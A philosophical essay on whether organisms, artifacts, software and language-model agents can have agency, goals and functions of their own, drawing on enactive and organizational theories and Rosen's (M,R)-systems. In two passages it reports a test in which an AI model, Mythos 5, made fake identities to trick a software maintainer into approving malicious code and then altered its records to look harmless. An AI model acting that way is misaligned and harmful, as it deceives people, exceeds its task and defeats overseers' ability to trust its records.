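Barandiaran and Almendros hesitate over interactional asymmetry. They call a language model fundamentally reactive because it has no internal state and a prompt starts it. But the model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. They concede that this feedback shifts the asymmetry towards the model, particularly when engineers add memory, planning and tools. Such a model can partly escape its reactive nature by "rewriting the landscape" it rolls through.

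### Memory and self-correction in current systems

The claim that a model has no internal state is true in a narrow sense. Since the weights stay fixed in ordinary use, the calculation for each new token depends only on them and the text so far. (Operators do store intermediate results to save time, but the computer could work them out again from the text.)

Barandiaran and Almendros suggest testing a model by asking it to think of a number and keep it secret. A simple chatbot can't do this, because no number exists until it appears in the conversation. A reasoning model can write the number in its reasoning, which the user may not see, and use it later if the operator's program keeps that reasoning in the record. An agent with memory can save the number in a file and retrieve it a week later.

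They compare such arrangements to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. In this comparison, the files are outside the system, which assumes that the system is the model alone. But they have just said that it's hard to tell what the system is. If it also includes the program that runs the model, the record and the files, then it has an internal state that affects what it does next. Whether these agents are merely reactive therefore depends on where we draw the boundary, which the individuality condition was supposed to settle.

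Being triggered by a prompt is also weak evidence against agency. The bacterium too responds to what it encounters, and the 2009 account doesn't require an agent to modulate its interactions all the time.

A recent incident suggests how far AI agents can now go in this respect. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) recounts a report by the UK's AI Security Institute on its tests of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. While pursuing the goal of a cyber-security test, the model researched the maintainers of a piece of software, created several fake identities, and tried to trick one of the maintainers into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. A fake identity changes how people will treat every later message, which is modulation in the 2009 sense, so the model seems to have been shaping the exchange along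 with the maintainers.

The claim that language models never correct their errors unless a user points them out has held up less well, and is now wrong. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves note that developers now often build planning and self-evaluation into reasoning models, which often recheck a step in their working and correct it without being asked. An agent that writes software can run its program, read the error message and fix the fault without anyone pointing it out. These systems still miss many errors.

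This removes one piece of evidence for the verdict on normativity but doesn't overturn it. The software agent's standard of success still comes from whoever set the task, and the model tends to check its work because training rewarded checking. Barandiaran and colleagues allow a norm to come from outside, as social norms do, if the individual adopts it and success or failure then affects the individual. Such an effect is hard to find in the Mythos 5 case, because the model would have had the same weights the next day whether or not the maintainer approved the code.

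Treating the whole loop as the system also makes the individuality condition seem easier to meet. While an agent is running, the program and the model would each stop without the other, which nearly satisfies the first part of the definition.

The requirement of adaptive modulation still excludes most of these agents. The bacterium's swimming helps keep its metabolism going, whereas an agent's steps usually bring it closer to finishing its task, at which point the loop ends. An agent would be harder to exclude if it had to earn the money for its own computing, or if its parts decayed unless it acted.

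Barandiaran and Almendros propose calling a language model an *interlocutor automaton*, a machine that can take part in a conversation without having purposes in it. The philosopher Luciano Floridi has described such systems as "agency without intelligence". Barandiaran and Almendros think collective human intelligence without agency is a more accurate description, because the abilities come from an enormous body of human writing. They don't rule out that future digital systems could be agents.

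### Anticipation and legal agency

The 2009 definition builds individuality and normativity into a single notion of autonomy and adds adaptive modulation to get agency. *A Matter of Time* (2026) separates four conditions:

| Condition | What it requires of a system | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | It regenerates the constraints it depends on, while exchanging matter and energy with its surroundings | A flame or a vortex |
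| Goal-directedness | It compensates for disturbances in ways that keep it viable | A process that settles into equilibrium, or a machine with a goal that a designer chose |
| Agency | It adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in the light of possible futures, using an internal organization that it maintains | A thermostat or other fixed feedback control |
| Open-endedness | It can change what it senses, what it can do and what counts as success | Learning that only adjusts settings within a fixed range of possibilities |

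The main thing agency adds to autonomy and goal-directedness is anticipation. A cell that speeds up lipid production after its membrane tears is autonomous and goal-directed, but it isn't yet an agent because it responds to damage that has already happened. The bacterium is a less clear case, because it makes its own sensors and swims towards sugar it hasn't reached, but López-Díaz and Gershenson also want the link between sensing and acting to be open to revision.

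They don't think every system has to meet the four conditions in a fixed order. For instance, a machine can pursue an assigned goal very effectively without having autonomy.

They also propose ways to measure the differences. To measure anticipation, an investigator uses the system's surroundings, history, sensory input and viability to predict what it will do, then predicts again after adding internal variables that may represent possible futures. The Anticipatory Modulation Index is L₀ − L₁, where L₀ is the prediction error without those variables and L₁ is the error with them. A positive value isn't conclusive, so the investigator should also disrupt the variables and see whether the system copes less well with new situations.

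An AI agent that keeps a written plan would probably do well on this measure. Knowing the plan helps to predict the agent's next step, and deleting it would disrupt the agent's work. But the calculation requires a measure of the system's viability, and for such an agent the only obvious candidate is success at the task, which someone else chose. The agent would score close to zero on another of López-Díaz and Gershenson's measures, the Semantic Closure Index. This is roughly the proportion of a system's means of turning signals into effects that the system itself produces or maintains, weighted by their importance. The agent's operator supplies nearly all of those means. López-Díaz and Gershenson accept that a non-living system could be an agent, but it would have to regenerate its own constraints, and planning ahead would not make up for failing to do so.

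Fourie's typology, published in August 2026, instead classifies the type of agency a system has. It does so by nature (moral or legal), mode (individual or collective) and locus (human or non-human), which gives eight combinations. Fourie places the 2009 conditions at the restrictive end of views on whether technology can have agency.

Fourie's distinction between legal and moral agency is useful for thinking about AI. Fourie defines legal agency as the ability of a legal person to create, alter or extinguish rights and duties by acting. A corporation has this ability as a collective, non-human agent, and the law doesn't require it to have a metabolism or norms of its own. An AI system with legal agency would be an individual, non-human agent. Fourie calls this combination controversial, and animals were the original candidates for it.

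Legal agency is derived, much like a thermostat's function, because people confer it for their own reasons. A legislature could therefore treat some language models as legal agents even if Barandiaran and Almendros are right about them. Fourie thinks the question is becoming more pressing because AI systems may pursue intermediate goals that nobody gave them, which can make it difficult to trace what they did to any particular person's action.

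## Precariousness and having something at stake

Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models have norms of their own partly because a model that acts badly doesn't risk its own existence. This assumes that a system must have something to lose before it can have goals. The assumption comes from the enactive approach to the mind, which grew out of Maturana and Varela's work on autopoiesis. Enactive theorists defend the assumption with the concept of precariousness.

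### Breakable things and precarious ones

Di Paolo calls a system's circumstances precarious if the processes that make it up would tend to run down or stop without the system's organization, in an otherwise equivalent physical situation. Suppose a biologist moves an enzyme from a living cell into a dish with the same temperature, acidity and chemicals. The enzyme works for a while, but eventually loses its shape, and nothing in the dish replaces it. The physical conditions have to match because boiling water would destroy the enzyme even inside the cell.

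A vase is easy to break but isn't precarious in this sense, because it stays a vase without any process to maintain it, and its clay doesn't depend on anything the vase does. Mutual influence between parts, such as a thermostat and a heater, isn't enough to make a system precarious either.

A candle flame meets the definition of precariousness because the processes that keep it burning die down together. So precariousness alone can't distinguish organisms from flames.

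Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility. They illustrate each with a glider in the Game of Life, a computer model in which the squares of a grid switch on or off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. A glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid. They argue that each type of fragility depends on which aspects of a system are hardwired into its definition and which emerge, and so fall apart without continual upkeep. The glider emerges from the rule, and a stray switched-on square in its path can destroy it. But the rule is hardwired, so the grid keeps updating whether or not it contains a glider. Much less is guaranteed in a living cell, because its own reactions produce the enzymes that speed them up.

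### Jonas on metabolism

A stone persists by keeping more or less the same matter, whereas an organism keeps its form while its matter is replaced. Jonas held that an organism's form and matter coincide only at death. He called the organism's freedom "needful" because it is free of any particular batch of matter but can't stop taking in more. Since the organism exists only by continuing to do something it could fail to do, he concluded that metabolism gives it a concern for its own being.

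He also thought that new kinds of freedom bring new dangers. An animal can notice food at a distance and go to it, but moving uses energy quickly, and the animal may have to last a long time between meals. Some insects, such as the water boatman, breathe underwater from air bubbles they trap with tiny hairs. This lets them stay under for longer, but it may be riskier than breathing at the surface.

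Jonas can derive concern from precariousness if "concern" means that the organism's existence depends on how its metabolism goes. If it means that the organism cares whether it exists, he needs another premise, which he drew from our own experience of being alive. The philosopher Evan Thompson (2011) describes living as "sense-making in precarious conditions", and this account depends on the same step. Sense-making means responding to things according to whether they are good or bad for the organism, which a bacterium might do without caring about anything.

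### Better and worse before death

Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, argued against Weber and Varela that autopoiesis by itself doesn't make some things good and others bad for an organism. A system either produces itself or it doesn't, so a cell with an hour to live is as autopoietic as a healthy one. For the same reason, autopoiesis can't have minor breakdowns, although Varela had written of both major and minor ones.

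The definition of autopoiesis also doesn't imply that a system will try to stay alive. A system with no means of compensating for disturbances could still be autopoietic for as long as it happened to be somewhere that suited it. Nothing in its self-production would lead it to leave a place where the food was running out.

Di Paolo's remedy is adaptivity, which Saborido and Moreno borrowed for their account of malfunction. An adaptive system can, in some circumstances, regulate its own states and its relation to the environment when it gets close enough to the limits of its viability. In doing so:

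1. it distinguishes tendencies that approach the limits from tendencies that recede from them, and acts on them accordingly;
2. it turns the approaching tendencies into ones that don't approach, or at least brings them closer to that, so that it doesn't cross the limit.

Suppose two cells each hold 12 units of sugar, and a cell dies if its store falls below 10. One is gaining a unit an hour and the other is losing one. Both are producing themselves, so autopoiesis doesn't distinguish them, but at this rate the second will reach the limit in two hours. If it is adaptive, it responds to the loss by burning less sugar or swimming somewhere else, and its store might level off at 11.

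The cell does this by responding to its present rate of loss, so it doesn't need to see into the future. Di Paolo can also now explain what makes a breakdown minor. A tendency is worse for the system the less time it leaves and the more effort it takes to correct, so losing half a unit an hour is less serious than losing two. And because the cell is responding to a sign of danger, it can make mistakes, such as swimming towards a chemical that only resembles sugar.

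Adaptivity solves the problem of degrees, but like Bich's regulatory control, it can't replace the argument that the limits of viability matter to the system.

### From stakes to goals

The claims of Jonas and Di Paolo combine into an argument that only a system with something at stake can have goals of its own:

1. If a system has a goal of its own, some outcomes are better than others *for that system*, whatever anyone else wants.
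2. Outcomes can be better or worse for a system only if it has something to gain or lose.
3. What a system fundamentally has to gain or lose is its own continued existence.
4. Its continued existence is at stake in what it does only if its parts would run down without its activity.
5. To pursue a goal, the system must also respond to the difference between better and worse.

The argument concludes that a system has goals of its own only if it is precarious and adaptive.

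A theorist who defines goals by feedback control will reject the first premise, since a thermostat corrects the temperature without being better off in a warm room. The second premise is hard to deny if "gain or lose" covers everything that can go well or badly for something. The argument depends most on the third premise, that anything with something to lose has its own existence to lose.

A bacterium with plenty of sugar and no threats would still be precarious, because its enzymes would decay and it would have to replace them. To make it invulnerable, we would have to make its parts permanent. Di Paolo says that life without precariousness would be "indifferent permanence", not a better life. That is plausible for the bacterium, which might keep swimming towards sugar even though sugar no longer did anything for it.

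It is less plausible for a person. If a novelist's body became indestructible, she would presumably still want to finish her novel. An enactive theorist can answer that she still has habits and friendships, which will fade if she neglects them. But then the third premise must be widened to include things she could lose other than her life. If her habits and friendships became permanent too, the argument would imply that she no longer had any reason of her own to finish the book, and it's hard to see why.

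*Every body's gotta eat* (Nave, 2022) discusses the control centre of Britain's electricity network, which keeps the network at 400 kilovolts by monitoring millions of sensors and calling on reserves when demand rises. The centre also runs on electricity, so if it fails badly enough, it will lose its own power once the backup generators run out. Its continued activity therefore depends on what it does, but its existence doesn't, because its transistors and copper wires stay intact when the current stops and it can carry on as before when the power returns. Nave argues that a cell's very existence depends on its activity, because without a supply of energy its structure disintegrates irreparably.

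A program with a backup has even less at stake than the control centre, because the operator can restore it on another machine. Any records it has made since the last backup may disappear, but lacking them wouldn't make the program decay.

But the ability to restart can't be the whole difference. Clinics keep human embryos frozen for years with their metabolism stopped, and some develop normally after thawing. Nave could reply that cold only suspends an embryo's precariousness. At body temperature the embryo has to keep metabolizing or fall apart, whereas a computer at its ordinary working temperature can be switched off for a month and then restarted. This reply seems right, but it makes precariousness depend on the conditions in which we consider a system.

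A program doesn't become precarious just because an operator will delete it if its score falls below some threshold. The threshold gives the program a limit of viability, and the program would look adaptive if it tracked its score and changed its methods before reaching that limit. But its parts still don't run down by themselves, so if the operator forgot to delete it, it would last as well as any other file.

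Predators also impose deadly penalties from outside, and nobody thinks this makes a rabbit's fear less its own. Unlike the deleted program, the rabbit was already maintaining itself before the fox arrived, so the fox threatens something that the rabbit's activity sustains. An AI agent that loses its computing power when its budget runs out is harder to classify if its own earnings pay for the equipment it runs on.

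A hunger striker knows that eating would keep them alive and refuses to eat. If survival set all of a person's goals, this refusal would have to be a malfunction. Jonas himself thought survival too narrow a standard for judging life. Feeling and perceiving help an animal survive, but it then strives to go on as a creature that feels and perceives, not merely to keep its metabolism running. Di Paolo likewise allows that several self-sustaining processes can exist in one body and conflict. The hunger striker may be sustaining a political commitment even though this harms their metabolism.

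A parent who dies saving a child doesn't fit this explanation so well. The parent's body, habits and commitments all end with the parent, so the action can't preserve any of them. A defender can say that only a precarious being could have come to care about the child, even though saving the child doesn't serve the parent's own existence. But the defender then gives up the idea that a goal is good for a system because it helps the system continue, and still needs a separate argument that only precarious systems can have goals at all.

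### Free energy and fragility

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle describes survival without mentioning fragile parts. It starts from the fact that living things keep returning to a limited range of states. A fish, for example, is usually in water. If p(s) is the probability of finding the fish in a state s, the *surprisal* of that state is −ln p(s), which is high when the fish is on a beach. Free energy is never lower than surprisal, so a system that keeps its free energy low also keeps itself out of improbable states. Nave's *A Drive to Survive* explains that, on this view, a living system survives by keeping to its most likely pattern of activity.

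Nave objects that a pendulum also returns to its most likely state, hanging straight down, after a push. The cybernetician Ross Ashby had accepted this consequence decades earlier. He thought that an organism differs from a pendulum only in the complexity of what it does to become stable again. Nave argues that organisms differ from machines in being intrinsically unstable, not in how they regain stability. A model with fixed parts and rules leaves out the work an organism does to rebuild its parts.

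Nave is also dissatisfied with the enactive definition of precariousness, which concerns processes that keep one another going. Nave wants to capture the mutual dependence between an organism's activity and its structure, and therefore prefers closure of constraints, which covers both.

Some supporters of the free energy principle accept the comparison with the pendulum. Nave reports that they have begun to use the principle to eliminate the idea of a distinctively biological purpose, so they would not see its failure to single out organisms as a flaw. Their position is consistent, but they no longer offer an account of what organisms have that pendulums lack.

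A supporter of the principle who wants to keep biological purpose can reply that the model may include the condition of the system's parts. If a cell's membrane thickness is one of the variables, a torn membrane is an improbable state, and repairing it lowers surprisal. The principle can therefore describe fragile things, but it can equally describe a bridge whose owners repaint it before it rusts. The modeller has to specify whether the system or someone else does the repairs, because the probabilities don't show this.

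The free-energy principle assumes a steady state whose statistics don't change over time. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022) argue in *Laying down a forking path* that this assumption is incompatible with enactive ideas. A caterpillar that stayed in its most likely states would never become a butterfly. A free-energy theorist might treat the statistics as steady over an hour but let them drift over a lifetime, which would work for a bacterium that is replacing its molecules but not changing its way of life. Chollat-Namy and Montévil (2025), in *What Drives the Brain?*, would object to this approach over longer periods, because they hold that organisms reorganize themselves in ways that nobody could list in advance.

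Nave argues convincingly against equating goals with stability. But even if a system can be stable without having a goal, it doesn't follow that a system must be fragile to have one.

### Whether fragility is part of what a goal is

Fragility may only explain how goals arose. Organisms that need food to avoid falling apart soon die out if they don't look for it, so natural selection favoured those that pursue what they need. That would explain why life and goals are so closely connected, but it wouldn't make fragility part of having a goal. Light explains why animals have eyes, but an eye in a dark cave is still an eye. Similarly, the bacterium with permanent parts would have inherited its search for sugar from fragile ancestors and could keep searching even though it was no longer at risk of falling apart.

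Barrett raises a related doubt about enactive theories, asking whether their appeal to norms brings genuine teleology back into biology or only explains the appearance of it in a more sophisticated way. If a bacterium could behave exactly as it does without being fragile, the enactive theorist has to say what it would lack.

The best answer is that a bacterium with permanent parts could no longer be wrong about what to pursue. Suppose a mutation makes an ordinary bacterium swim away from sugar. It swims efficiently and corrects any departure from its course, so judged by feedback alone it is doing well. But it is starving itself, and because it is precarious, its present condition counts against its new direction. If the same mutation occurred in the bacterium with permanent parts, nothing about its present condition would favour either direction. On this view, fragility explains where goals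 came from and still provides a standard for judging them.

Selected-effect theorists can appeal to a different standard. They can say that the mutant is wrong because its ancestors survived by swimming towards sugar, a reason that holds whether or not its parts are permanent. An enactive theorist will object that ancestry makes no difference to the bacterium now, which reopens the older dispute over history and function. Corti's question also remains, because the fact that the bacterium will starve doesn't yet show that it ought to swim the other way.

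Even if the answer succeeds, it explains needs better than goals. The mutant needs sugar but steers away from it. To describe its mistake, we have to distinguish what it is pursuing from what is good for it. Precariousness explains fairly well why sugar is good for the bacterium, but which way it steers depends on how its sensors and flagella are connected, and the bacterium with permanent parts could have the same connections.

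## Whether designed artifacts and software can have functions of their own

Organizational theorists have said much less about artifacts than about organisms. Mossio and colleagues put off an account of artifacts in 2009, and their later papers turned to reproduction, teleology and the role of history without providing one. Mossio and Bich use artifacts mainly as a contrast with organisms.

*New Perspectives on Artifactual and Biological Functions* describes artifact functions as a largely overlooked topic. *Artifacts and organisms* looks for one etiological theory that covers both natural and man-made things, and considers combining the view that functions are selected effects with the view that they are the contents of somebody's intentions. Such a theory doesn't need to depend on whether an artifact maintains anything, so it can't replace the account that Mossio and colleagues had in mind.

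Three things might prevent a computer program from having functions of its own. Somebody designed it, other people made the machine it runs on, and it may be the wrong kind of thing to maintain itself. These are easy to confuse because all three seem to be true of ordinary software.

### A cell made in a laboratory

Suppose chemists buy lipids, enzymes and RNA and put together the simple cell with a membrane, an enzyme and a template. They chose every molecule, so the cell is clearly an artifact. But once it is running, its constraints renew one another, and after a few weeks it may contain none of its original molecules. Its membrane has the function of holding the template's building blocks together, just as a membrane would in a cell that grew in a pond.

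Under the organizational definition, functions depend on what a system does now, regardless of how it began. A theorist who thinks that the organs of Bickhard's chance lion have functions therefore can't use the synthetic cell's origin as a reason to deny it functions.

The chemists may also have a purpose of their own, such as getting the cell to produce insulin. The insulin gene then has a derived function, while the membrane has an intrinsic one. The gene has no function for the cell, which uses energy to make insulin but doesn't benefit from it.

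A synthetic cell would not descend from earlier organisms, but such descent would be a poor condition for having functions, since the first cells on Earth had no parent cells either. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, treat descent as part of what it takes to be alive, pointing out that organisms come from earlier organisms, whereas flames appear spontaneously. An organizational theorist who made it a condition for having functions would also give up a main advantage claimed over selected-effect theories.

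Design could also matter by determining where the system begins and ends. Citing Jonas, Tomczyk (2024) writes in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that artificial systems have no boundaries of their own because a designer always supplies them. This is true of most robots, but the synthetic cell makes its own membrane after the chemists have made the first one. Moreno, who helped write the 2009 definition, also allows for artificial agents. In *On Minimal Autonomous Agency*, Moreno considers the simplest possible agent, whether natural or synthetic, and argues that anyone who wants to build one has to learn from how biology produced agents.

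### Implants and spare parts

A pacemaker meets the contribution condition because it keeps a patient's heart beating, but it fails the production condition because the patient's body didn't make it and can't repair it. By the 2009 definition, it is therefore useful to the patient, as oxygen is, but has no function.

This result is odd because the patch of heart tissue that normally sets the beat has a function, and a pacemaker does the same job. It is a little less odd given Mossio and colleagues' view that useful things are subject to the same norms as functional ones. We can then still say what a pacemaker is for, and that one with a flat battery isn't working as it should. But the comparison with oxygen isn't quite right, because a patient's need for a steady heartbeat helps explain why the pacemaker is in their chest.

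A transplanted kidney grew in another body, but the recipient's blood feeds it, and molecules from the recipient's food soon replace its own. If "produced" means "first made", the kidney never gets a function in its new body, which is hard to believe. Montévil and Mossio's definition of dependence handles this case better because it covers repair as well as manufacture. It allows the kidney, but not the pacemaker, to belong to the recipient's closed organization.

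The rest of the patient's body keeps its closure in both cases. If doctors replaced every organ with a device that the hospital serviced, the patient might survive but the closure would be gone, as it was for the cell that received fresh enzyme every hour. So who replaces a system's parts matters more than who made the first ones. A robot built from purchased parts could qualify as self-maintaining if it then made and fitted its own spares. Ordinary robots and computers depend on people to make and fit their replacement parts.

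### Organisms and algorithms

Software raises a further difficulty because a program doesn't seem to wear out or get rebuilt. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that algorithms can't be agents in the way organisms are. He adopts the philosopher Daniel Nicholson's contrast between organisms and machines. Both have purposes, but an organism's goals originate within its own organization, while someone outside a machine imposes its goals.

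Jaeger defines a machine as a mechanism with a purpose imposed by an external agent. This makes the contrast between organisms and machines true by definition, but it leaves open whether everything built from computer chips has to be a machine in this sense. His argument depends more on three claims about how organisms and algorithms work.

Jaeger claims that organisms manufacture themselves. In a cell, metabolism makes proteins, which work only after they have folded into the right shape. Folding requires the right conditions inside the cell, and transport proteins in the membrane maintain those conditions. These proteins must also be made and folded, so each process relies on the others. By contrast, people provide an algorithm's environment, data and target. Jaeger thinks this is true even of a language model, because completing text, however general, is still a task that someone set.

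He also claims that organisms have no separate hardware and software. Engineers keep the two apart so that one computer can run any program. In a cell, the genes specify the enzymes that read them, as if the tape in a tape recorder had to produce the playback head. Moreno and Etxeberria (2005) similarly observe that in the simplest organisms, building the body and acting on the surroundings are both metabolic processes, which we can separate only in thought. A robot's motors, by contrast, usually play no part in making the robot.

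Finally, Jaeger uses the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, every problem has a definite start and end, with a finite set of routes between them. Jaeger says algorithms operate in small worlds, while a bacterium lives in a large one, where nobody has listed the problems and it has to pick out what is relevant to its survival.

The claim about small worlds has turned out to be a poor predictor of what AI can do. Jaeger inferred from it that algorithms can't deal with ambiguous or ill-defined situations. But language models now routinely work out what a vague request means, and nobody gave Mythos 5 a list of possible moves when it tried to trick a software maintainer with fake identities. Jaeger could correctly answer that the model still only chose tokens from a fixed set, but a world that contains everything people can write is too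 large for its size to explain why a system couldn't cope with ambiguity.

His premises also differ in how much they cover:

| Premise | What it covers | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| AI programs don't produce the constraints they depend on | Present systems | A program that helped to make and repair its own hardware |
| Hardware can't rebuild itself flexibly enough | Present materials | New materials |
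| Hardware and software are separate | All ordinary digital computers | A computer whose activity built its own circuits |
| An algorithm's world is fully specified in advance | All algorithms | A reason to reject Jaeger's description of algorithms |
| A simulation of an organism is always incomplete | All algorithms | A flaw in the mathematical argument, which comes from Rosen |

Jaeger accepts that programs can simulate self-production, but says that no current AI method is based on it. He also predicts that if anyone creates artificial general intelligence, it will come out of a biological laboratory, so he doesn't think human origin is the obstacle.

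Even the premises about all algorithms leave open whether an algorithm could be *part* of a self-maintaining system. The RNA template in the simple cell can't maintain itself either, and would soon fall apart in a test tube, but it has a function in the cell. Suppose that a program ran a factory that made and replaced its own equipment, including the chips that stored and ran the program. The program would control the making of the chips without being used up, and the chips would keep the program in existence. Nobody has built such a factory, and it would be extraordinarily difficult to do so, but the definition of closure doesn't exclude it.

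Jaeger also requires the algorithm to generate its hardware according to its own intrinsic goals, and he says we don't know what kind of computer would give it such goals. On the organizational account, this gets the order backwards, because a cell has goals only as a result of maintaining itself and doesn't need them to start.

He is more convincing when he says that an algorithm doesn't use energy to persist, since people can store it, erase it and load it again. A running program is a little more fragile than a stored one. In ordinary computer memory, the electric charges that represent the data leak away in a fraction of a second unless a circuit keeps restoring them. But the circuit does this whatever program is running, and the program does nothing to maintain the circuit.

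### Whether the material matters

A hammer can be made of wood or steel, as long as it drives nails. Soto and Sonnenschein say that organisms are different, because their functions can't be separated from the DNA, proteins and membranes they are made of. They take this to suggest that agency can't be separated from living material either. They add that an AI system couldn't maintain itself, reproduce or generate its own hardware, and that it is unclear whether the system or its creator would judge its success. They think a machine that appears to be an agent reflects the agency of the people who made it. They conclude that machines are unlikely to develop agency of their own, which is a weaker claim than that they can't.

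Bianchini (2023), in *Autopoiesis of the artificial*, concludes that an autopoietic machine could be made of artificial materials, because Maturana and Varela defined such machines by the relations among their processes and didn't specify a material. He finds that most AI systems lack the main features of autopoiesis, but he thinks this limitation could in principle be overcome. He considers chemical approaches to AI the most promising way to do so.

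Bianchini is right about the definition, and closure of constraints doesn't require proteins either. Every known organism contains them, but that shows only what has worked so far. The material still matters, because a system that continually rebuilds itself needs parts it can make while running. Cells make proteins in warm water, whereas making a silicon chip takes temperatures that would destroy a working computer. A self-maintaining computer would therefore need either a separate factory or very different components.

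Soto and Sonnenschein also deny that viruses are agents, because a virus needs a host cell to replicate. A program that copied itself from one server to another would be in much the same position, since it would always run on hardware it hadn't made.

Tomczyk suggests that if anyone creates an artificial autonomous system, it will be functionally indistinguishable from a living organism without being alive. She argues that a person and a device can together meet Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions for agency, even though the combination isn't alive as a single entity. But she accepts that the combination meets them only because the person is alive. Her argument therefore shows at most that an agent can combine living and non-living parts, and she leaves wholly artificial systems for separate treatment.

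### Systems that revise their goals

Another approach focuses more on what AI agents do than on what they are made of. In *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, published in January 2026, Haidemariam proposes *synthetic teleology*, the engineered capacity of an artificial system to generate and regulate goals by continually evaluating itself. Older AI systems reasoned about how to reach a goal specified for them. According to Haidemariam, an agentic system also reasons about the goal itself, in a repeated cycle of perceiving, evaluating, updating its goals and acting. Haidemariam gives an equation for this cycle and suggests measures of purposiveness, such as how well a system recovers after a disturbance.

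Suppose a company asks an agent to reduce its electricity bill. The agent decides to find out which machines run at night, learns that they have to run then, and looks for a cheaper supplier instead. Nobody gave it either of these intermediate goals, and it dropped the first for a good reason. "Synthetic teleology" seems a fair name for this kind of goal-setting.

But the agent is maintaining a goal, which is different from maintaining the system that has the goal. Haidemariam cites Maturana and Varela and uses "operational closure" to mean a system's ability to stay coherent as its circumstances change. In Maturana and Varela's theory, however, the processes produce the system's components. A thermostat that adjusted its own target temperature to save fuel would be regulating its goal, but somebody else would still have to repair it.

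Farnsworth (2018), in *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, holds that autonomous agency requires both organizational closure and an internal goal, and that only organisms have so far shown both. Synthetic teleology is at best a theory of the internal goal. On the organizational account, a goal doesn't become a system's own merely because nobody assigned it.

### Artifacts as parts of their users' organization

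A pair of glasses helps its owner to read, work and cross the road safely. The owner earns money and pays an optician to repair the glasses and eventually replace them. So the glasses help to maintain a person who maintains them, somewhat as a heart helps to maintain the body that maintains it.

Mossio and colleagues come close to this idea with their example of a nose that holds up glasses, since holding up glasses relies on a regime that includes technology and dealings with other people. Applying the same reasoning to the glasses gives a middle position, on which an artifact's function is real but isn't its own.

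The glasses' function is real because they help to keep their owner going, whatever anyone thinks about it. But the function isn't their own, because its standard comes from the owner's organization. A cracked lens is bad for the owner and makes no difference to the glasses. The same could be said of a heart, which has no interests apart from the body's, but the body makes the heart, while the owner relies on an optician for the glasses.

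This creates a problem with closure. The requirement of direct dependence was meant to exclude the village of hunters and cooks, but it seems to exclude glasses too, because many steps come between an owner's better eyesight and the grinding of the next lens. A theorist can either keep the requirement and say that glasses, like pacemakers, are useful but have no function, or relax it, give glasses a function, and find another way to exclude the village.

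Tomczyk would count a person and a device, such as a smartphone or computer, as a single agent when the two continually affect each other, though the intention and responsibility remain with the person. She also allows the agent's boundary to depend on the observer's perspective, since someone using a phone usually thinks of it as a separate tool, while someone studying the task may treat the user and the phone as one system. But then whether the phone has a function or is merely useful also depends on the observer's perspective.

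The middle position fits tools better than toys. A kite is for flying as clearly as a thermostat is for regulating heat, but it doesn't obviously help to maintain anyone, so the maker's intention seems to explain its function better. Some artifacts also serve one organization while harming another. A slot machine helps to maintain the casino that services it, even if it ruins the people who play it.

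A language model that answers a company's customers can have a function in this sense. It helps the company make money, and the company spends some of that money on running the model. (An agent that pays for its own computing is a harder case.) A thing can be part of someone else's organization and also have an organization of its own. A baker feeds a sourdough culture because it makes bread rise, but each yeast cell also makes its own membrane and enzymes. A language model that the baker uses to order flour, by contrast, has a function only in the bakery.

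## Closure to efficient causation and whether organisms can be computed

Jaeger's claim that a simulation of an organism is always incomplete comes from Robert Rosen, who thought he could prove it. Rosen began in 1958 with a mathematical model of how a cell keeps replacing its own enzymes. In his 1991 book *Life Itself*, he concluded that no computer could fully capture an organism. The biology in the model is fairly uncontroversial, but the conclusion has been disputed ever since.

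Rosen took some of his vocabulary from Aristotle, as Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009) explain in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*. If b = f(a), the question "why b?" has two answers. Rosen calls a, the material that became b, the *material cause*, and f, which turned a into b, the *efficient cause*. When an enzyme acts on sugar, the sugar is a material cause and the enzyme is an efficient cause.

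We can also ask "why f?". Rosen thought that in physics the only answer is that f is a law of nature. For an organism we can say more, because it makes its own enzymes. A system is *closed to efficient causation* if it produces everything that causes a transformation in it.

### Metabolism, repair and replication

Rosen treated an enzyme as a mathematical map, a rule that assigns an output to each input. Glucokinase, for example, converts glucose and ATP into glucose 6-phosphate and ADP. He then combined all of a cell's enzymes into one map, f, from the set of possible inputs A to the set of possible outputs B. It takes a collection of raw materials a and gives a collection of products b. This map is the cell's metabolism, the M in "(M,R)-system".

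Enzymes wear out, so the cell must keep replacing them. Rosen therefore added a map Φ, which takes the products b and yields f. He called it *repair*, the R in (M,R)-systems. Letelier, Soto-Andrade and colleagues prefer "replacement" in their reconstruction of the model, *Organizational invariance and metabolic closure* (2006), because the cell makes new enzymes instead of mending old ones.

Whatever carries out the repair wears out too, so Rosen needed another map, β, which takes f and yields Φ. He called it *replication*, although it has nothing to do with having offspring. The model now has three equations:

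f(a) = b (metabolism)  
Φ(b) = f (repair)  
β(f) = Φ (replication)

But something has to make β, something else has to make that, and so on without end. Rosen stopped this regress by arguing that b, which metabolism already produces, can serve as β.

Each repair map that the cell could have had yields some metabolism when applied to b. If no two of these maps yield the same metabolism, only one could have produced f from b. That map is Φ, and β is the map that takes f back to Φ. Once we know which repair maps are possible, b determines β completely, so the cell needs no further map.

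This only works if applying the repair maps to b is *invertible*, meaning that different repair maps always give different results. If any map could serve as repair, two maps could give the same result for b but different results for some other collection of products, and f wouldn't determine which one the cell had. The possible maps must therefore be restricted so that a map's result for b determines its results for everything else. Rosen often wrote as if every map were allowed, which Letelier and colleagues show to be a mistake. They conclude that there can be only about as many possible metabolisms, and as many possible repair maps, as there are members of B.

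### An example in clock arithmetic

Rosen never gave an example of a system that meets the condition. Letelier and colleagues construct one from the numbers 0 to 11, replacing any larger result with its remainder after division by 12, so 35 becomes 11. A and B are both this set of twelve numbers. Each possible metabolism multiplies its input by a number c. Each possible repair map has a number k and takes b to the metabolism that multiplies by k × b. A repair map restores the original metabolism only if k × b equals c.

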